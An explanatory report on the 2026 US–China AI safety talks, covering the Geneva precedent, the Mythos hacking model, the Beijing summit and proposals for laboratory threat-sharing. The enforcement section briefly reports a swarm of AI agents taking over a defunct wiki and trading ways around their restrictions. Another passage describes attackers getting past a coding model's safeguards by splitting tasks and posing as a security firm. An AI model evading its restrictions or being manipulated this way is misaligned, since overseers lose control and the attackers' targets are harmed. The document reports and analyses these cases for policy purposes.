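# The US–China AI safety talks of September 2026

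## Why the two governments agreed to talk about AI

On 20 September 2026, American and Chinese officials met in New York to discuss the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), as well as trade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the US side. President Donald Trump and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, then held a summit in Washington, which ended with the announcement of a standing dialogue on AI and a channel for the two governments to tell each other about serious AI incidents. Officials on both sides describe their countries as the world's two leading AI powers. The two countries are also rivals in AI, and the US restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China.

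The diplomacy uses a few technical terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, which lets people run or alter the model outside its maker's control. Safeguards are the training, filters and account checks that make a model or its provider refuse harmful requests.

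The Biden administration sent a delegation to meet Chinese officials about AI in 2024, so the New York meeting was not the first of its kind, although news reports often called it the "first official talks". Quartz (2026), relaying a Reuters report of the plan in July 2026, more accurately called it the first official AI dialogue between the two countries under Trump.

### The Geneva talks of 2024

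In November 2023 President Joe Biden and Xi met at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that government experts from both countries should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met once, in Geneva, on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024), the US delegation's leaders were Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council (the president's foreign-policy staff) and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology. Their Chinese counterpart, according to the Chinese readout translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, was Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania. The talks were between officials below the rank of minister.

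The delegations spent most of the meeting explaining how they saw the risks of AI and what their governments were doing about them. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). The Chinese protested against US restrictions on their AI sector and argued that the United Nations should take the leading role in governing the technology. Each government then issued its own summary, and PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reported both complaints. The meeting produced no joint statement or decisions, as observers had expected, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024).

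In late August 2024 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, spent two days in Beijing with Wang Yi, China's most senior diplomat. They announced no date for a second round of AI talks, but agreed to hold one "at an appropriate time", in the words of the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024).

Biden and Xi went further than their envoys had. At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, they affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made that statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2024) reported for Reuters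 that an official Chinese summary made the same point, so both governments had put it in writing, though in separate documents.

The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons and leaves open what AI may do in systems that warn of an attack or advise commanders. The US readout does not define human control or provide a way to check that either side keeps the commitment. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command and communications is unrealistic. He wants the two countries to agree on red lines and more detailed rules for assessing the risk. The Lima statement was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two governments in mid-2026, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic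 Complexities*.

The planned second round of talks did not go ahead after Trump returned to office in January 2025, according to *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned within days of the Geneva meeting that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. But the change of president cannot be the whole explanation, because the Biden administration had eight months after Geneva to hold another meeting and did not.

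Rush Doshi, who negotiated for the Biden administration, blames the weakness of the talks on China's decision to send its foreign ministry instead of a technical agency, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*. The foreign ministry was in charge, but both governments' readouts also list officials from China's science and industry ministries and its internet regulator. Analysts at the Asia Society fault both sides because diplomats and generalists ran the channel, and no institution with both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them helped sustain it. Neither the channel nor Center's post at the State Department survived the change of administration.

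Trump and Xi touched on AI when they met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Scholars at Fudan University record that AI was on a list of areas with good prospects for cooperation. But no formal discussion of AI risks followed that autumn or winter.

### Mythos

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced a frontier model named Claude Mythos Preview, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available because of its skill at hacking. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that in a few weeks of testing Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit to crash a system or break into it. These included vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser.

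For example, Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for tight security, that let anyone who could connect to a machine running it crash the machine. It found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a common component of video software, where automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching the error. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. Mythos found nearly all of these vulnerabilities, and worked out how to exploit many of them, without human steering.

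Work of this kind used to require expertise that few people have. A model that does it cheaply is useful to both defenders and attackers, and Anthropic tried to give defenders a head start. It shared Mythos with eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and with more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix their own flaws. Anthropic said it would not release models this capable more widely until safeguards could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. It also warned that such abilities would soon spread, possibly to developers less careful about how they released them.

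Officials in Washington worried first about banks. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, met Wall Street leaders at the Treasury to make sure they knew of the danger and were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026). The Treasury then worked with the eleven largest banks to repair their software. Officials feared above all that non-state actors, such as criminal and terrorist groups, would use Mythos to disrupt markets and the financial system, David Lawder of Reuters reported in May.

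Beijing's worry was different. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society writes that Chinese officials were sceptical at first, seeing Mythos as American hype or a pretext for cutting China off. They then grew concerned that American companies might build powerful hacking tools and deny them to China, while Chinese telecoms networks, infrastructure and logistics systems stayed exposed to them. A bank in Shanghai, unlike one in New York, could not use Mythos to find its own weak points before an attacker did.

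In April, at a closed meeting in Singapore hosted by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff to let China use Mythos, and they refused. The meeting was a Track II dialogue, an unofficial exchange without government delegations. US officials told the New York Times that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request, and the National Security Council reacted with alarm, according to Telecomlive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*. The officials were inferring Beijing's approval. In August, Bloomberg's sources said Chinese officials saw Mythos as a potential offensive weapon and still resented being denied it, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*.

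The American government feared that Mythos would reach third parties, and the Chinese government feared that it would stay in American hands. Both fears gave a reason to talk. Washington could press Anthropic to restrict access to its model, but it had no similar influence over Chinese developers. If one of them released an open-weight model with similar abilities, any criminal group could download it. Lee points out that Beijing had an interest in rules on misuse and in a way to communicate during a crisis. In the same DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, suggested that Washington at least consider letting China share in the defensive uses of such models.

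Chinese foreign-policy figures were asking for talks before anyone outside Anthropic's circle had heard of Mythos. According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called at Davos in January for a revival of the government dialogue, and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at Munich in February. Mythos then gave both governments a specific danger to discuss and a reason to do it soon. Lee writes that it "at least partly" drove the momentum before the May summit, which seems right.

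### The Beijing summit of May 2026

Trump was due in Beijing in mid-May for the first visit to China by a US president since 2017. On 6 May the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that the two governments were considering official AI talks and might put the subject on the summit's agenda. Bessent was leading the American side, and Beijing had not yet named his counterpart. Reuters could not immediately confirm the story, according to The Standard's *US China weigh launch of official discussions on AI*. The Decoder reported that the plan was for regular meetings on AI models that behave in unexpected ways, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools. An AI hotline was also under discussion. China's foreign ministry said only that the two sides were in touch about the visit.

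Bessent made the matter public on 14 May, in an interview on the sidelines of the summit. "The two AI superpowers are going to start talking," he said in CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026). He said they would set up a protocol on best practices to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Bessent had singled out the last of the three dangers in the Journal's report. He spoke of the protocol in the future tense, although CNBC's article opened by saying that the two countries had unveiled one.

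In The Sun Daily's *US and China discuss AI guardrails in Beijing talks* (2026), he also said that Washington was willing to talk because "we are in the lead", and that he did not think the discussions would be happening if China were that far ahead. In the same article, he called the Chinese "substantially behind us" and said that the United States would write its own best practices and values into the rules and "then roll those out to the world". The size of the lead was open to dispute. The scholars at Fudan University cite figures from Stanford's AI Index and the ranking site Chatbot Arena that put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. Those figures predate the announcement of Mythos, so they may understate the capabilities American laboratories already had.

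Semafor reported on the day of the interview that some politicians in Washington distrusted China but saw value in a channel for talks, while others thought a dialogue could backfire. The disagreement did not follow party lines neatly. Andy Kim, a Democratic senator and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted to see the details.

Flying home on 15 May, Trump told reporters that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together" on AI guardrails. Asked which ones, he replied, "standard guardrails that we talk about all the time". The two leaders had signed nothing on the subject, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit's achievements, published on 17 May, covers an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, annual farm purchases of at least $17 billion, two new boards for trade and investment,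 rare earths, beef, poultry, Iran and North Korea, but does not mention AI.

Official confirmation came from China on 19 May, when foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two heads of state had had constructive exchanges on AI and had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He spoke of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, a much wider subject than Bessent's, and gave no agenda or date. The record was thin for a commitment between two presidents, consisting of Guo's answer at a press briefing, some remarks by Trump on his plane, and Bessent's interviews.

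Bessent gave another interview the same day in Paris, where he was attending a meeting of G7 finance leaders. He counted the planned AI protocol among the summit's most important achievements, along with the trade and investment arrangements, which makes the protocol's absence from the fact sheet harder to explain. He told Lawder that the aim was to keep powerful models such as Mythos, or tools from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, from spreading to non-state actors. American and Chinese officials, he said, would probably begin consultations within four to eight weeks. AI Safety in China noted shortly afterwards that China had not confirmed that timetable. The eight weeks ended on 14 July, and later that month Reuters reported plans for a first meeting in September.

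## How the meeting was arranged and who negotiated

In July, Reuters reported the month planned for the talks, and in early September it reported a rough date. Neither government had yet confirmed the plan. American officials responded to the September report with inconsistent statements. Bessent did not confirm that AI was on the agenda until four days before he met the Chinese delegation.

### The planning, July to September

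On 21 July, Reuters reported that the two governments would discuss AI in September, citing five people familiar with the matter (Chen, 2026, *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say*). Four of the five said that Bessent would lead the American side. The talks would probably take place before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September, but the two governments had not settled the dates. Three of the sources said that preparations were at an early stage and that the place, the agenda and the other participants were still undecided.

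Neither government confirmed this account. The White House, the State Department and the Treasury did not immediately respond to Chen, and neither did the Chinese ministries and agencies that Reuters contacted by fax. Beijing had made no public comment on the talks since its foreign ministry confirmed them in May. One source said that the Chinese authorities would spend another month deciding which officials to send, and from which ministries. Paul Triolo told Chen that a first meeting was unlikely to solve any major problem, but that the two sides might try to agree on basic definitions, such as what counts as a frontier model.

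The July report was right on every point it treated as likely. The talks took place in September, before the summit, and Bessent led the American side.

The two governments were in contact through the summer, mostly about trade. At the end of July Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, spoke by video for more than an hour with He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier in charge of trade talks, to prepare for Xi's visit, according to Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026). Bessent's written statement about the call covered rare earths, farm goods and the new trade and investment boards, but did not mention AI. But in other preparatory meetings, Chinese officials repeatedly told the Americans how important the AI talks were to them, according to three people who spoke to Reuters.

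On 4 September, Chen (2026) reported in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* that the talks were tentatively planned for mid-September, citing two people with knowledge of the planning. The sources again named Bessent as leader and gave some of the American agenda, including cooperation against cyberattacks that use AI. They warned that the agenda and the participants could still change. Chen described the talks as the first official ones "devoted exclusively to AI" since Trump returned to office.

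What American officials said in reply depends on which version of the article one reads, because news sites carried at least three:

- In the version on an American radio station's site, Chen quotes the Treasury as saying that it had no meeting planned.
- In the version that the Indian site ThePrint carried, a Treasury spokesperson said that the two sides "may meet in October" to discuss the technology.
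- In the version that GDN Online carried, an official at the White House denied that there were any plans for a meeting on AI in the middle of the month. The same denial appears in Reuters' *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026), which an Indian newspaper ran on 7 September.

In the first two versions the White House declined to comment.

All three statements were poor guides to what happened, since Bessent and He discussed AI in New York on 20 September. They may still have been accurate in a narrow sense. Chen had written about a meeting on AI alone, and no such meeting took place that month. An official who knew only of a trade round in New York could truthfully have denied that an AI meeting was scheduled. Alternatively, the two governments may not yet have decided to add AI to the trade round, or Washington may not have wanted to announce the talks so early. The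 public record does not show which explanation is right.

On 16 September, Bessent said in a statement that the United States was "open to discussions on avoiding shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). People familiar with the plans told Axios that the two sides would meet for several hours in New York that weekend to discuss AI, trade, rare earths and other economic issues. They said the agenda would stay flexible and lower-ranking officials might continue the talks on Monday.

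This was the most accurate of the advance reports, because it correctly gave the place, the weekend and the mix of subjects. Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the talks had focused on trade and AI, according to Reuters' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). In the Chinese state press, China Daily's *China, US delegations hold trade talks in New York* (2026) described the meeting as being about economic and trade issues, while the headline on Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentioned only AI.

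Reuters' September sources were therefore right about the leader and nearly right about the date, but wrong that the talks would cover only AI. The error matters when comparing these talks with the Biden administration's, because the 2024 Geneva meeting was only about AI, while the New York meeting was a trade round with AI on its agenda.

### Why the Treasury led

A finance ministry is an unusual choice to negotiate about the safety of AI models. A senior administration official explained the choice to Axios by calling Bessent and Greer "the point guys on China". Trump had given Bessent authority over the trade negotiations, and the AI dialogue grew out of them, according to the Asia Society. Its analysts also say Bessent has a long-standing interest in AI.

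Bessent had taken a leading role on the subject by the time of the Beijing summit. He announced the planned protocol on 14 May, saying he wanted "the most innovation and the highest level of safety" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). In June he was one of the few cabinet members beside Trump at a G7 press conference, at an event where the administration and the heads of leading AI companies discussed an American-led effort to coordinate global AI standards.

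Bessent had also helped to calm a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, according to Curi and Caputo. Their sources described him as reasonable and said that private companies and the operators of critical infrastructure trusted him. That was useful for talks with China because Anthropic had made Mythos, the model that worried both governments most, and an American negotiator would have needed the company's cooperation to promise anything about it.

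Two other parts of the administration had a claim to lead the talks. The Commerce Department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the Asia Society considers the most expert part of the US government in testing frontier models. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, under Michael Kratsios, had helped write the administration's AI strategy. But the two were at odds in early September, according to Axios' *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop* (2026). Their quarrel may have made it easier to leave the China talks with Bessent, although he had held that role since the spring and would probably have kept it anyway.

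The main argument against having the Treasury lead the talks is that it knows little about AI models. The Asia Society pointed out in June that the department has not traditionally had a major role in the US government's work on AI, and Bessent's small staff would struggle to coordinate all the agencies that wanted to take part. If the two sides wanted to agree on when a model's hacking ability becomes dangerous enough to report, for example, they would need people who know how to measure that ability, and the Treasury would have to borrow them from another agency.

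Putting AI on a trade agenda meant that a dispute over another issue could delay the AI talks, and there were many such disputes that summer. In the week of the July video call, the administration announced plans to ban Chinese robots and power inverters as threats to national security. One person familiar with the trade talks told Axios that China "has continued to escalate and cause chaos" and that there would be consequences.

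Negotiators can also trade safety commitments for concessions on other issues. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in May that Washington should reject any "chips for safety" deal, in which it would relax its controls on exports of advanced AI chips to China in return for Chinese promises on AI safety. Such a deal is easier to propose when the same officials are negotiating about both technology and trade, though Carnegie was not criticising the Treasury's role.

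The Treasury had the advantage of a working channel to China. The Geneva talks had lapsed after one meeting, while Bessent and his Chinese counterparts had already met in several cities and could arrange a call with a vice premier when they needed one. The president also listened to Bessent. The Asia Society's analysts rate the Treasury's standing in AI policy above that of the White House cyber office, which was competing to oversee frontier models at home. A Treasury secretary can add technical experts to his delegation, whereas experts without a senior patron would find it much harder to get a meeting with a Chinese vice premier.

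The Geneva meeting offers some evidence on how much expertise matters, but accounts of it conflict. Carnegie says the American delegation included technical experts who wanted to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign-policy specialists who wanted an end to export controls. The Asia Society blames a shortage of technical expertise on both sides. In Carnegie's account, bringing experts did the Americans little good because the Chinese had come to talk about something else. If the Asia Society is right, replacing diplomats with trade officials would not fix the main problem with the Geneva talks.

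On balance, the Treasury was a sensible choice to open the talks, but it was poorly equipped for the technical work that any agreement would require. That work would depend on whether Bessent brought in the agencies that test models.

### The Chinese delegation

Beijing took longer to settle on a leader, at least in public. On 4 September one of Reuters' two sources said that He Lifeng could lead the delegation, but that Beijing might consider alternatives such as Ding Xuexiang. The choice would help determine what kind of talks these would be.

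He Lifeng was Bessent's natural counterpart, both because of his responsibilities and under diplomatic protocol. He is a vice premier and a member of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, and he oversees finance, domestic commerce and trade negotiations with the United States. His senior negotiator in the 2025 trade rounds was Li Chenggang, China's international trade representative and a vice minister of commerce.

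Ding Xuexiang is also a vice premier but ranks higher, as one of the seven members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's top leadership body. Chen describes him as a confidant of Xi who coordinates China's policies on technology, AI and semiconductors. If Ding had led the delegation, Bessent would have negotiated with an official directly responsible for AI, and the talks would have looked less like a round of trade talks.

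In the end, He Lifeng led the Chinese side, and Greer joined Bessent on the American one, according to The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). The choice of He Lifeng fits poorly with a source's statement to Reuters in July that Beijing wanted technical discussions on AI, not political ones. But Washington had put its trade negotiators in charge, and sending Ding would have broken the match in rank and role that diplomats usually try to keep. He Lifeng also had some influence over AI policy. The Asia Society's analysts write that his allies still carry weight in the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, which has a growing role in AI.

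China's negotiator nonetheless outranked the foreign ministry department head who had led its delegation in Geneva. A vice premier can take a proposal to Xi far more directly than a department head can. Like Bessent, however, Vice Premier He would have to rely on other agencies to judge what a particular model can do.

### Kratsios and Yin in North Carolina

Reuters' source also named two officials who knew the technology better and might attend the September talks, Kratsios and Yin Hejun, China's minister of science and technology. They had met days earlier in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on the sidelines of a two-day meeting of G20 ministers. Kratsios' office and the Commerce Department co-hosted the event, according to the department's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026).

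Kratsios told reporters on 1 September that his bilateral meeting with Yin had been "great", according to Rozen and Whittington of Reuters. He also said that China had signed the Carolina Principles, American-backed guidelines on regulating new technologies, but did not give reporters a copy. The Chinese embassy did not immediately respond to a request for comment. Bessent also had contact with Chinese officials that week, at a separate meeting of G20 finance ministers, where he described the exchanges on AI as "limited".

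The news site Domino Theory took these encounters as a sign that the talks had already begun unofficially, and saw some common ground in the Carolina Principles. Under the principles, governments should apply their existing rules for each sector to new technologies, and pass new laws only for "novel considerations" that those rules do not cover. This common ground is narrow, because agreeing to discourage new laws on AI is different from agreeing on how to prevent or report a dangerous incident. China's signature also did not show that it had accepted Washington's view of regulation, since China already has rules written specifically for AI, including one that requires companies to submit models to its internet regulator for security tests before public release.

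The Chapel Hill meeting shows that the two governments could also have held AI talks through their science officials. Kratsios and Yin had the more relevant portfolios, but Bessent and He were already negotiating with each other and had a summit to prepare.

### Unofficial channels

Private citizens and semi-official groups carried messages between Washington and Beijing while the governments were still arranging the meeting. These intermediaries used Track II talks, such as the April meeting in Singapore, and Track 1.5 dialogues, in which officials take part unofficially alongside scholars and business people.

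A Track 1.5 dialogue took place in Beijing on 25 August, the third in a series that began in 2023. The hosts were the Communist Party's International Department, which handles the party's foreign relations, and the Asia Society. *Third China-US Track 1.5 Dialogue held in Beijing* (Feng, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports that about 40 people attended. The Chinese participants included officials from government departments and local governments. The Americans Feng mentions came from "strategic and business circles", among them John Thornton, co-chair of the Asia Society's board.

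AI was one of many subjects. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) lists it between healthcare and food security as an area for more exchange and cooperation, but gives no details of what anyone proposed. Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who took part, wrote on social media that the two sides had discussed AI guardrails. The day before the dialogue, the American participants met Wang Huning, another of China's most senior leaders. According to the Chinese account, they agreed on the need to guard against risks such as those from AI.

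These accounts contain no negotiating position. Wang Yiwei of Renmin University in Beijing told the Global Times that such dialogues are valuable because participants can discuss sensitive issues and pass workable proposals to decision-makers. Officials from several Chinese departments attended the meeting, four weeks before the New York talks, and could take American ideas about AI directly back to their government. The published accounts do not identify any serving American official who could have done the same with Chinese ideas.

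Track II talks on AI had been going on for much longer. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing run one of the best-established dialogues, on AI and national security. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes its survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust", since both countries see a danger that AI could accidentally escalate a conflict. Participants can explore a problem before their governments take a position on it. NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) reports that by mid-September an informal network of think tanks and universities was holding such conversations. Experts told NPR that the two presidents had little chance of changing their countries' mistrustful relationship on AI.

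Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive, co-chairs an unofficial "Track II" dialogue on AI between the two countries. In the weeks before the New York meeting, he sounded out Chinese contacts on American proposals for the government talks, according to one of Chen's sources. His Microsoft background may have helped, since Reuters reported in August that few foreign technology companies had closer ties with Beijing than Microsoft.

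A go-between like Mundie lets Washington find out whether the Chinese would accept an idea before Bessent formally proposes it, and drop the idea without a public refusal if they would not. The account of Mundie's role comes from one anonymous source, who did not say which proposals Mundie took to the Chinese or how they responded.

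## The US proposals on cyberattacks and on laboratories policing themselves

On 4 September, before the delegations met, Chen reported for Reuters on two American ideas for the talks, attributing both to the same anonymous source. The United States wanted to work with China on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. It had also floated asking AI laboratories in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that could help prevent such attacks.

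Nikkei Asia's reporting two days later partly supports this account. Stan (2026) writes in *What the US-China AI talks are really about* that Nikkei, citing people familiar with the preparations, put AI-directed cyberattacks at the top of the American list for Xi's visit to the White House. But Nikkei was describing the presidents' summit, not the Bessent talks that Reuters covered. Stan credits the self-policing proposal to Reuters alone, so it rests on one person's account. A different idea emerged from New York, a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported the next day in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

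Reuters' source did not explain what joint monitoring would involve. The two governments might, for example, exchange figures on past attacks or warn each other about one in progress. Either way, they would depend heavily on what laboratories notice and choose to pass on. A company that sees stolen passwords and strange connections to its network often cannot tell whether a person or an AI agent is behind them, but the laboratory that runs the attacker's model can see the instructions given to it.

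### The voluntary approach in US policy

Asking laboratories to police themselves matched the administration's approach at home. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to need special care. Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order gives no authority for compulsory licensing. In early September the government had still not released its criteria for these reviews, according to Chen.

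The order also required Bessent's department, the Treasury, to set up a clearinghouse that resembles the proposal to China. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could use it to share the software flaws they find, verify them and coordinate repairs. The administration launched it on 14 July as Gold Eagle, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. Its intended participants are government agencies, American infrastructure companies and open-source software partners. Bessent therefore came to New York with some experience of voluntary sharing, although only among organisations whose interests mostly aligned.

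Domino Theory criticises the June order on the grounds that the government will review only closed models, which leaves out open Chinese ones. The order's text does not distinguish between open and closed models, but a Chinese company that plans to publish its model's weights has little reason to show them to the NSA first.

The Carolina Principles, which China signed at the start of September, gave the voluntary approach some international backing. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reports that all the G20 members endorsed them but that they are not binding. In the G20's *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), ministers pledge to promote "voluntary international cooperation" and "best practice knowledge sharing". An American negotiator could cite those words in support of sharing between laboratories, but they would be weak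 support because the document does not mention AI or cyberattacks. The ministers also call on members to develop their own policies and preserve their national sovereignty.

Self-policing was also an awkward offer to make to Beijing. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Chen that the Chinese side was concerned about whether the United States regulated its most advanced models enough. Leaving oversight to the companies would not have eased that concern.

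### How laboratories share information about threats

A laboratory that runs its model on its own servers can see how customers use it. Threat sharing turns what one laboratory sees into a warning for others. It usually involves four steps:

1. Automated filters scan requests and answers for signs of hacking, such as repeated attempts to write code that breaks into a particular company's network. Staff then examine the suspicious cases.
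2. Investigators look for other accounts that the same people control, by comparing payment details, internet addresses and the wording of requests. They also work out how the attackers got past the model's safeguards.
3. The laboratory closes the accounts and adjusts its filters to catch the same method next time.
4. It passes on technical indicators, which are traces that others can search for, such as internet addresses, malicious files and the prompts that defeated the safeguards. Other laboratories check their own records for them, and governments and likely victims check their networks.

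Anthropic described a case of this kind in November 2025. Two months earlier it had noticed suspicious use of its coding tool, Claude Code, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The attackers had about thirty targets around the world. They split their work into harmless-looking tasks and told the model that they worked for a legitimate security company. Anthropic spent ten days tracing the operation. It banned the accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

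American laboratories already exchange information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded non-profit. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to testimony to Congress by its executive director, Meserole (2026). They signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the three kinds of information that the agreement covers:

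- weaknesses in models, including "jailbreaks", which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards
- threats to the models themselves, such as details of people who try to steal or tamper with them
- dangerous capabilities, such as skill at hacking or at helping to make biological weapons

Members may use the information they receive only for safety and security, such as improving their safeguards or testing their models. They have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, among other things, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum wants to bring in other frontier companies and build channels to governments, but its published plans do not mention Chinese laboratories.

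Another obstacle to Chinese membership is that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models through distillation (Bloomberg, *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China*, 2026). The companies would be unlikely to want to discuss their detection methods in front of those competitors. An exchange with Chinese laboratories would probably need a separate channel, limited to attacks by third parties.

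Chinese laboratories have no publicly known equivalent of the Forum. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance, but these mainly concern how each company tests and manages its own models. A joint scheme would therefore have to connect a working American network with Chinese companies that have no public record of sharing this kind of information even with each other.

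The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes continuous sharing of this kind from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after an event that meets set criteria. The self-policing proposal concerned continuous sharing. The notification system that emerged in New York is closer to incident reporting, which requires less of the participants because they need to communicate only when something serious has happened.

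### Enforcement and espionage

The reported proposal includes no inspector and no penalty. A laboratory that found embarrassing misuse of its model could keep quiet about it, and neither government would necessarily know. Laboratories can also miss incidents. *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (Khalid, 2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI's own agents took over a defunct German software wiki in spring 2026 and posted there about 18,000 times, trading ways to get around their restrictions. Khalid points out that neither this incident nor the later breach of the AI company Hugging Face involved a Chinese model, laboratory or engineer. That made it harder for Washington to cite its own laboratories as proof that self-policing works.

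Some American experts doubt that Beijing would take part in good faith. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire expects it would not and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. The China specialist Melanie Hart says in Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026) that Beijing used the Biden-era talks mainly "to gather information about the United States".

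The Anthropic case shows how this could do harm. If Anthropic was right about who the attackers were, sending its indicators to the Chinese government during the investigation would have revealed to their sponsor which accounts Anthropic had found and how. The group could then have moved to new accounts and changed its methods. Beijing denies that it sponsors such attacks, but an American laboratory would have to act on its own assessment.

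Limiting the exchange to non-state actors, whom Bessent had worried about since May, would reduce this danger. But investigators often do not know at first who an attacker works for, and a laboratory that waited until it was sure might send its warning too late to be useful. Some attackers also work both for a state and for themselves. In 2020 the US Justice Department charged several members of APT41, a Chinese hacking group that security researchers say has both spied for the state and stolen for its own profit.

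American laboratories could also easily misjudge which details a foreign intelligence service would find useful. In testimony to a congressional commission on China, Lohn (2026) described many AI developers as relative newcomers with little experience of sophisticated espionage, whose business depends on giving huge numbers of people access to their technology.

Supporters of cooperation mostly answer these objections by proposing more limited cooperation. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want a modest exchange of technical best practices, including on cyber threats, rather than a negotiated agreement like an arms-control treaty. Without binding promises, there is less to enforce. Kyle Chan of Brookings supports non-binding guidelines and sharing "limited information" about misuse and safety incidents, according to Tech Policy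 Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. Samm Sacks of New America, a US think tank, also expected limited results, but told Chen that a channel for sharing observations and jointly monitoring incidents would be an important start.

Laboratories already publish some of this information. The Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists at least seven public reports by OpenAI on misuse of its models between February 2024 and June 2025, which Chinese intelligence officers can read. Sending Chinese laboratories similar material about criminal groups, after closing the groups' accounts, would reveal little more about how American laboratories detect misuse. That version of the proposal seems worth trying, but it would give only limited help against an attack already under way, when speed matters most.

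### Legal obstacles

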